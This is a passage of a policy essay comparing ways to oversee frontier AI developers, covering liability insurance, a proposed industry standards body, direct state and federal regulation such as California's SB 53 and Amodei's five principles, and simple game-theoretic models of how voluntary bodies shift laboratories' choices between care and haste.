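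Now suppose the law requires only $1 billion of cover, and the developer expects to escape paying for damage above that. The premium falls to $10 million, and the safeguard saves only $5 million of it, so the developer does better without the safeguard. The developer's incentive to adopt safeguards therefore depends largely on how much cover the law requires. If the requirement is low, the insurer has little financial reason to help prevent the worst accidents. If it is very high, no insurer may have enough capital to sell the policy.

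Frontier AI is also unfamiliar to insurers. A car insurer has millions of drivers and decades of accident records, so it can price an individual driver quite well. An insurer of frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen clients and no record of the worst accidents. Insurance also depends on most clients not having an accident in the same year, but a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. A cautious insurer might therefore exclude cyberattacks and weapons from its policies, and then it would have no reason to inspect for them.

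Still, insurance is the only one of the four designs in which the overseer loses its own money when it's wrong. A certifier paid per audit loses at most its reputation and its licence. US states already supervise insurers, but they mainly check whether an insurer can pay its claims and treats customers fairly, so for AI someone would also have to decide which risks a policy must cover.

Insurance also conflicts with Ball's plan. An insurer cares about a harm because the developer may be liable for it, and Ball's certificate removes much of that liability. If a government simply adopted both, companies would be insured against lawsuits that could not succeed. It could instead combine them by protecting certified developers only from liability above a certain sum and requiring them to insure everything below it.

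### Who would trust the body, and what would it see?

The most useful criticism of the FINRA model is that Hassabis's plan leaves most of the important choices open. It comes from Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article that proposed tying the companies' money to access. They think a body of this kind could work, and they want it to succeed.

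Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that other countries would accept the body. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to let an American institution funded by American companies set international standards. The American public may not trust it either if it tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting a budget for assessing effects on people's rights. Hassabis hopes that an American body would lead to shared international standards later. I think it is better to involve other governments from the start, because a government is more likely to adopt rules it helped write. But this would be slower, and a board that has to settle arguments about employment may have less time to deal with bioweapons.

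Access is a more basic problem, since a company can still withdraw it. Hassabis would address this in the compulsory second stage, when a company that withheld its model would lose the US market. The three critics propose multiyear agreements that would secure access from the start. These agreements would also cover unreleased models, filling a gap in Hassabis's plan. Because his plan counts its 30 days back from a release, testers might never see a model that a company kept for its own research, however dangerous it was.

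Few people can test a frontier model properly, and most of them work for the companies. An industry-funded body could match their pay, as Hassabis intends, but its staff might still leave after a couple of years to join a company like OpenAI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to make evaluation a profession, with scholarships in exchange for service, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. In the meantime, companies could lend engineers to build shared testing tools. Building a profession is sensible but slow, since a student who starts on such a scholarship now would graduate well after Hassabis's body was supposed to open.

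The proposal addresses the problem of industry money by dividing the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards-writing. Companies would pay for the shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, such as RAND, which has experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. This division is meant to avoid the problems of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and whose failures damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

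The division makes financial sense. Writing standards mostly takes people, while testing at scale takes enormous amounts of computing power, so the companies would pay for the most expensive part without funding the work of defining "safe". But the evaluators would still depend on equipment the companies paid for, and they would need a way to keep it running if the companies lost interest.

Testing would also create secrets. A body with access to every company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. The three critics suggest publishing a general rating, giving the detailed findings to the company in confidence and classifying the most dangerous details. They want these categories settled before the first alarming result, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits.

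Their last objection is a problem for any plan that ends in a pass or a fail. They would rather certify a company's procedures and continuing monitoring than a particular model on a particular day, because benchmarks go out of date, testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and developers change their models after the test. But under that approach, the government couldn't easily keep an unsafe model off the market if the developer's procedures were good. If Hassabis's second stage ever arrived, it would probably need both kinds of check, with a short list of test results bad enough to stop a release however good the developer's procedures were.

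### How the plan lost its government half

The White House had already shown that it would accept little compulsion. In late May 2026 it invited AI executives to the signing of an order on testing frontier models, then called off the event after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut the maximum review period from the 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. It also ruled out any interpretation that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

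The administration could have adopted the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan under that order with few changes, but not the second stage, a preclearance requirement that was supposed to make the rules binding.

For a few weeks it seemed he might get further. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan within a day, and even Musk called it a good starting point. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Under the proposal, banks that were worried about cyberattacks would have set the standards together with the AI companies.

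In that account, the new regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gadinis describes a Treasury version that would have reported to a Treasury official, so either the plan changed or the two accounts are based on different drafts. The SEC would have been an odd choice because its main job is to protect investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. It was also unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

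The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had run into trouble by August. The draft order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. In July, Hassabis had told Axios that what he was hearing from officials was "very positive". Officials evidently found it easier to support the general idea of a regulator than a specific proposal with a named supervisor and a list of prohibitions for companies.

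The companies went ahead without the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly confirmed the work three days later. By then, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

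Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan lists its reported functions as setting standards for testing models before release, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors. The body Hassabis described would have tested models itself, whereas the Authority might only write the standard and approve the auditors who apply it. That would cost less and avoid concentrating the most sensitive findings in one place, but the Authority would rely on auditors whom the companies may choose and pay.

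Much less is known about its powers. It's unclear whether the companies have agreed that the Authority can expel a member or publish a failed audit. It's also unclear whether independent members would control the board, whether other developers could join on equal terms and whether a member could leave without penalty. The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but in early December there was still no confirmed appointment, launch or charter.

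Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has warned that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", as TechCentral reported. He says the Basel committee's banking standards worked because ignoring them brought penalties. Like the accounting standards board, the Basel committee has no legal power of its own and relies on national regulators to make its standards binding. His example therefore supports a division of labour like the one Hassabis proposed in July, but the Authority now lacks a government willing to make its standards binding.

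The White House accord also gives the government a small role, but it carries no penalty. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed it. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Authority is meant to certify auditors, but if it opens early in 2027, three of these companies will already have chosen theirs. It would then have to decide whether to approve firms that its own founders had hired.

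## The case for direct regulation by the state

Supporters of direct regulation want a public authority that can test a frontier model without its developer's permission and keep it off the market if it is too dangerous. Many of them point to aviation. US airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and if a fault emerges later, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type without the manufacturer's consent.

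In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for binding regulation of AI like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, with the FAA as a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). His company, Anthropic, would be among the first to be regulated. American carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator can order a recall, while a new drug or airliner needs approval first. Amodei wanted something closer to approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

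### Why supporters won't rely on the companies' consent

If a model helps someone release a virus in one city, the virus could kill people on another continent who have never used a chatbot or agreed to an AI company's safety policy. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide alone how much risk everyone else should accept.

Courts usually deal with harm to outsiders after it happens. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let early cases go ahead. But a lawsuit cannot compensate the dead, and it can recover only as much as the defendant has. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world nearly $14 trillion in lost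 output by 2024. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If Anthropic caused an epidemic on that scale, its entire value would cover roughly a tenth of the economic damage.

Rules have to apply before the harm occurs, and American regulators have seldom managed that. According to the Los Angeles Times column, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash. Doctors identified black lung, the coal miners' disease, in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Supporters see this record as a reason to legislate early, though it is also a reason to doubt that Congress will.

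Supporters of state regulation also distrust relying on companies' consent because companies compete. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months and decides to study each new model for 90 days before using it to help build the next one. It would lose its whole lead by waiting alone, but would keep its place if the law made everyone wait. Anthropic's practice fits this logic. It is trying out a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Part of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, but competition probably explains much of it.

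A promise among companies to wait would be voluntary, and Amodei thinks a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Third Way, a centrist US think tank, makes the same complaint about voluntary testing in *Check Before Launch*. It wants to keep models that fail a government review off the market.

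Supporters also say that only a government answers to voters for decisions like this, and they are right that a company's board doesn't. But most of the people a frontier model could harm live outside the United States and can't vote there, so even an American regulator would answer to only a small share of them.

### Wheeler would let companies help write rules that governments enforce

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, AI executives asked for a common standards body led by the United States. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who dismissed voluntary standards as mere suggestions, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the offer with changes. He wants governments and civil society to help the industry write the standards, and regulators to enforce them.

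Wheeler separates technical standards from behavioural ones. A technical standard might set how one company's AI agents exchange messages with another's, and the industry already writes those. A behavioural standard would govern how a company treats everyone else, such as whether it must let outside developers connect to its models or submit to audits of its conduct. He expects the companies to prefer a body that sticks to technical questions, because it would spare them different rules in every country while governments appeared to be doing something.

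One of his precedents is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It can't fine a bank, but a country that ignores it can end up on a blacklist, and foreign banks then become wary of doing business there. His other precedent is the Basel committee, which central bankers set up in 1974. (He says the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis, but that crisis led to the committee's Basel III rules, not its founding.) In both cases public authorities wrote and enforced the standards, which is a bigger role for the state than Hassabis or Gadinis proposes.

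Much of Wheeler's agenda concerns competition, and a body that had to decide who gets access to computing power as well as how to test for bioweapons might take years to do either. His criticism of the White House accord is stronger. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets the companies decide what their own oversight covers and how far it goes.

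### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, presents what Amodei calls an early outline of federal legislation, based on five principles.

1. Risk assessment requirements. A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. According to Hot Air, it would disclose serious incidents to the public but could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators alone.
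2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, by a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
4. Speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. This is the 60- to 90-day wait, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend it.
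5. Pacing the frontier. A regulator could stop the training or use of a model above certain capability thresholds if safeguards had not improved to match.

Unlike Hassabis's plan, Amodei's would cover models that a company does not release. Unlike Ball's bargain, it would leave companies that obeyed the new law open to lawsuits. Amodei also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

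Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Others suspect Amodei's motives. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accuses him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues, and of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Hot Air adds that many likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, which is a good reason for strict conflict-of-interest rules. But self-interest does not explain the liability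 proposal well, since Amodei is arguing against a legal shield that would benefit Anthropic.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi supports the plan's direction but doubts that its first three principles would constrain companies. The leading companies already test their models and write risk reports, and he doesn't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. The fourth and fifth principles are harder to game because an inspector can more easily check whether a company waited 60 days than whether it thought hard about risk.

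### Does a private body delay a law or prepare one?

A safety authority set up by the industry gives senators who oppose a testing bill an easier argument than claiming that testing is unnecessary. They can say that the authority is new, that its chief executive is widely respected, and that Congress should give it two years. Khan cites Meta as a precedent. From about 2018 the company announced a series of self-governance measures that, in her view, mostly served to forestall government scrutiny, and jury trials have since shown that it concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. At the signing of the White House accord, President Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation", which suggests that he was not preparing the public for legislation. Ramos suspects that Amodei's September proposals, which included an industry standards body, were also meant to forestall government regulation.

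So far, though, AI bills have mostly failed for reasons unrelated to private safety bodies. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, it argued that Congress should set the rules.

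The case for preparation has better evidence, because one voluntary practice has become law in several places. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. A year later Amodei observed that the three leading developers published such policies although no federal law required it, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. He was arguing for a national transparency standard and against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

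California was the first state to act. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, counted three states with such laws by August 2026.

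California's SB 53 makes AI developers' safety commitments legally binding but lets the developers write most of them. Each developer must set its own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before it is held back, and then follow them. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. TheZvi takes this as a sign that companies can submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make their actual decisions. Keeping two documents may also be ordinary legal caution, since a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to put its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

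SB 1047, which failed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it went well beyond what they were already doing. The bill that passed a year later stayed close to their existing practice. Legislators could copy from voluntary frameworks, which probably made a law easier to pass, but those frameworks may also have determined how demanding the law would be.

### What the European Union can do

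The EU also drew on companies' safety frameworks, but it gave them more legal backing. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply, and one of its main commitments is to write and follow a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

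Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, including its source code, without the company's agreement. No American state has a comparable power. The Commission can also act against the model itself, whereas California mostly punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks or hiding information.

Legal duties work only if someone notices when they are broken. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the Act's reporting duty depends on an unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. If companies can't tell what they must report, a regulator may learn about an incident from the press rather than from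 the company.

### OpenAI's plan to override state laws

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress take over the regulation that California, New York and Illinois have started, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common core of the three state laws, including published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It would add yearly outside audits and, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, a compulsory CAISI evaluation before the most capable models were released publicly. It would also override state laws on the same risks.

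A developer in Texas or Utah would take on a federal duty it may not have now. If California legislators decided after an accident that published frameworks weren't enough, they could no longer require anything stronger, because only Congress could. California's attorney general would probably also lose the power to enforce SB 53, unless Congress gave it back. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" but doesn't say who would impose them. If enforcement went to a federal agency under an administration that disliked regulation, companies could face the same rules with less risk of a penalty.

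CAISI could not block a release. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the evaluation deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. This would protect companies from agency delays, but it would also let Congress make the requirement ineffective without repealing it, by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time.

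The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting duties as a list when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The order matters for the states because, if Congress overrode their laws at once and CAISI took three years to become ready, the evaluation that was supposed to justify the change would be missing for those three years. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first evaluations. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and would leave states their full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong federal framework.

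There is a democratic argument for OpenAI's position. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that when Congress does nothing, 300 million Americans live under California laws they never consented to. A single rulebook would also be cheaper to follow. But a federal minimum would protect people in states that lack such laws while still letting Californians ask for more. The three state laws are also similar enough that complying with all of them probably costs companies of this size only a modest amount.

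The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, falls somewhere between these positions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their framework would be good enough if followed as written. SB 53 doesn't require that judgment. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting, but according to an explanation Trahan published in November, more protective state laws would survive. Another House Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wants the government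 to review the most advanced models itself.

### Slow, political and short of experts

Opponents of direct regulation have strong replies. One is that legislatures move slowly, a point Amodei himself makes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Another, from Wheeler, is that lawmakers may define the future by what they know today. A law that listed particular tests would soon be out of date, so Congress would have to let an agency choose and change the tests. That would give the agency more discretion, which people who fear political abuse want to avoid.

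The administration has already used its discretion to control AI without a statute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that it publicly opposes an "FDA for AI", yet improvised controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

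*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, offers a partial remedy. The government could act only above a clear threshold of catastrophic risk, and it would have to justify any attempt to shut down a model to a judge. A draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers sets the threshold at materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is easy to apply after a disaster, but before a release somebody has to predict whether the model would cross it, and officials who wanted to punish a company could exaggerate the risk. Review by a judge is therefore more useful than the threshold.

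The state's shortage of expertise is partly due to a lack of money. CAISI had $15 million and needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Associated Press gives an even lower figure for the budget. More money won't fully solve the problem, however. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale, so a private body would face much the same shortage at first.

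Aviation also shows that a state can hold a power but lack the knowledge to use it. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months. An AI regulator that relied on companies' staff in the same way might repeat the failure, but a purely voluntary body couldn't have grounded the planes.

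### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It still isn't clear who will write a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

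A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable. Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the current count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

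Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance of passing, such as requiring companies to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and tighter export controls on chips. Whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress might also win enough Republican votes. Congress could attach some of these measures to must-pass bills, such as the yearly defence bill, which a president is more reluctant to veto. A power to block models is less likely to win the support of a president whose own order on frontier testing rules out compulsory licensing.

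The states face no such veto. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If several of them pass laws stricter than SB 53 in 2027, developers will have more reason to want a federal law and to insist that it override state laws.

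## How a body without sanctions can change a company's choice

A safety body that can't fine or block a company can still make rushing less profitable, or make its managers less comfortable with rushing. It has five main ways to do this, and each depends on conditions that often don't hold.

### Five kinds of pressure

Publicity works if executives care what people think of them, and many do. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews that Braithwaite and Brent Fisse held with executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. The scandals rarely did serious damage to profits, and few executives feared that they would. But the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies', which they saw as priceless. A bad report can therefore hurt even if customers ignore it. But the body must be free to publish, and it must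 name the company. It should also test several companies in the same way, because a company can easily dismiss a bad result when nobody knows how its rivals would have done.

Executives also watch each other. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They risked little by doing so. Peer pressure works only if executives can see whether a rival has kept its word, and if they need each other's good opinion. It can also make safety worse. Rost points out that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Peer pressure also has little effect on executives who reject the whole idea. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to stall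 the White House's plan for an AI regulator by publicly opposing it, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

A certificate is worth money to a company if others treat uncertified companies worse. A hospital group might buy only certified models, or an insurer might charge an uncertified developer more. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, call this kind of benefit an "excludable good" because only members get it. But buyers of frontier AI mostly worry about their own risks. A hospital wants to know that a model won't leak patients' records or make up a drug dose. It has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that is less able to help strangers build a bioweapon.

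An insurer would care about people harmed by strangers only if the developer were liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds such liability unlikely for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it is so hard to prove who caused them. Legislators would have to change liability law before insurers had a reason to press developers about these harms, so even private pressure from insurers depends partly on the state.

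Employees can tell a body what its tests miss. Braithwaite watched safety directors at coal mines take a government inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a fix. In the nursing homes he studied in Australia and the United States, inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. Inspectors who looked friendly when they arrived learned more than those who looked tough, which is encouraging for a body that cannot impose sanctions.

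However, the safety directors confided in the inspector because he could make head office spend the money. Other informants talked partly because they hoped to escape punishment by cooperating, a motive that disappears if the regulator never punishes anyone. An AI safety body without sanctions would need to offer something else to an engineer who risks their job by talking to it, such as confidentiality and a good chance that the company's board will hear the warning.

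Fear of a worse law makes companies more careful if they think the law is likely, dislike it more than being careful, and believe that their own care will make it less likely. Australia shows how the last condition can fail. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI told the government about the June 2026 breach of its health portal only in September, in a message to a general email inbox that staff check once a day. The mandatory rules the government then proposed would apply to every frontier AI company operating in the country, as Piper Alderman notes, so a company that had promptly reported every incident would also come under the new regulator.

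The threat in the United States is vaguer. 李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further. The companies could interpret that as a warning or as permission to delay.

### Two laboratories choose between care and haste

A simple game with invented numbers shows how a threat of law differs from a certificate. Two laboratories each choose to be careful or hasty. Being careful might mean finishing the safety tests before a release, and being hasty means skipping some. If both are careful, each earns 6. If both are hasty, each earns 3. If only one is hasty, it earns 8 and its careful rival earns 2.

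Each laboratory does better by choosing haste, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival does not choose haste, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore choose haste and get 3, though both would prefer the 6 they would get if neither did.

Now suppose that if either or both laboratories rush, there is a probability *p* of a law that reduces each laboratory's earnings by 6. A laboratory that rushes while its rival is careful then expects to earn 8 − 6*p*. When *p* exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 6 it earns from mutual care, so mutual care becomes stable. Mutual haste also remains stable, because a laboratory whose rival is rushing faces the same risk of a law either way, and switching to care would lower its expected earnings from 3 − 6*p* to 2 − 6*p*.

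Suppose instead that there is no threat of law, but certification is worth *m* to each careful laboratory. Against a careful rival, a laboratory earns 6 + *m* from care and 8 from haste, so care is better once *m* exceeds 2. Against a hasty rival, it earns 2 + *m* from care and 3 from haste, so care is better once *m* exceeds 1. Once *m* exceeds 2, then, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, and mutual haste is no longer stable.

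The table gives one laboratory's expected earnings, with its own choice first and its rival's second.

| Choices | No pressure | Law, *p* = 1/2 | Certificate, *m* = 3 | Law, *p* = 1/6, and certificate, *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Hasty, careful | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Careful, hasty | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hasty, hasty | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The certificate works better than the law because it rewards only the careful laboratory, while the law applies to both laboratories. Bad publicity, contempt from peers and unhappy staff work much like the certificate if they hurt only the laboratory that rushed. The last column combines a threat and a certificate that would each be too weak alone. Together they make care the better choice whether the rival is careful or hasty, because the threat reduces the temptation to rush ahead of a careful rival and the certificate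 makes up for the risk of facing a hasty one.

If a weak certificate is used alone, with *m* at 1.5, one laboratory does best by being careful and the other by being hasty, and the hasty one earns more.

With the law at *p* = 1/2, a laboratory does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. A body that checked both laboratories and told each what it had found could therefore change their choices without any power over them. With no threat and no certificate, this reassurance would be useless, because a laboratory that felt sure of its rival's care would be careless and take the payoff of 8.

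Fudenberg and Koh study a richer game, also without government intervention, in which the shared danger is a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company chooses how fast to develop at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the most capable model gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the game with the threat of law. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable.

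The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so they can tolerate a great deal of danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that profits would grow 20% a year if both raced and 12% a year if both kept pace with safety research. If they start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by racing as long as the risk of disaster is below about 8% a year. They would then race even if they trusted each other completely, so a body that builds trust between them wouldn't help. Changing their choice would take something that made them count other people's losses.

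Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy undermines restraint where restraint is possible. The longer a company can hide a more capable model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the time they stay hidden, if the companies let it tell their rivals enough.

### The free-rider problem

A company that helps prevent a law helps all its competitors, including those that did nothing, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) starts from the same problem with pollution, where what is sensible for each firm can harm everyone.

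In the game so far, one hasty laboratory is enough to trigger the law. Suppose instead that there are five laboratories and the chance of a law equals the share that are hasty. One laboratory's haste then adds a fifth to the chance of a law that would lower its payoff by 6, an expected loss of 1.2. If haste still raises its payoff by 2, it will rush and leave the other four to protect the industry's reputation. All five can reason this way, so the threat of a law won't keep them careful, even though a law is certain if they all rush.

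Australia is closer to the original version, because an incident at one company was enough. Each company's care therefore matters more to the others, but one careless company can also waste everyone else's restraint.

Companies can free-ride inside a voluntary body as well as outside it. A member that skips its tests but keeps its certificate earns 8 + *m* against a careful rival, compared with 6 + *m* if it is careful, so the certificate no longer affects its choice. If auditors catch half of the hasty members and the body withdraws their certificates, *m* has to exceed 4 instead of 2 for being careful to always be the better choice. A body with poor tests therefore needs a more valuable certificate, though buyers who know the tests are poor will value it less.

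### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, thought regulators wasted too much effort arguing over whether to punish companies or persuade them. They proposed a pyramid of responses, in which a regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion and moves up only if the company refuses to cooperate. In their example, the higher steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a suspended licence and finally a revoked one. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

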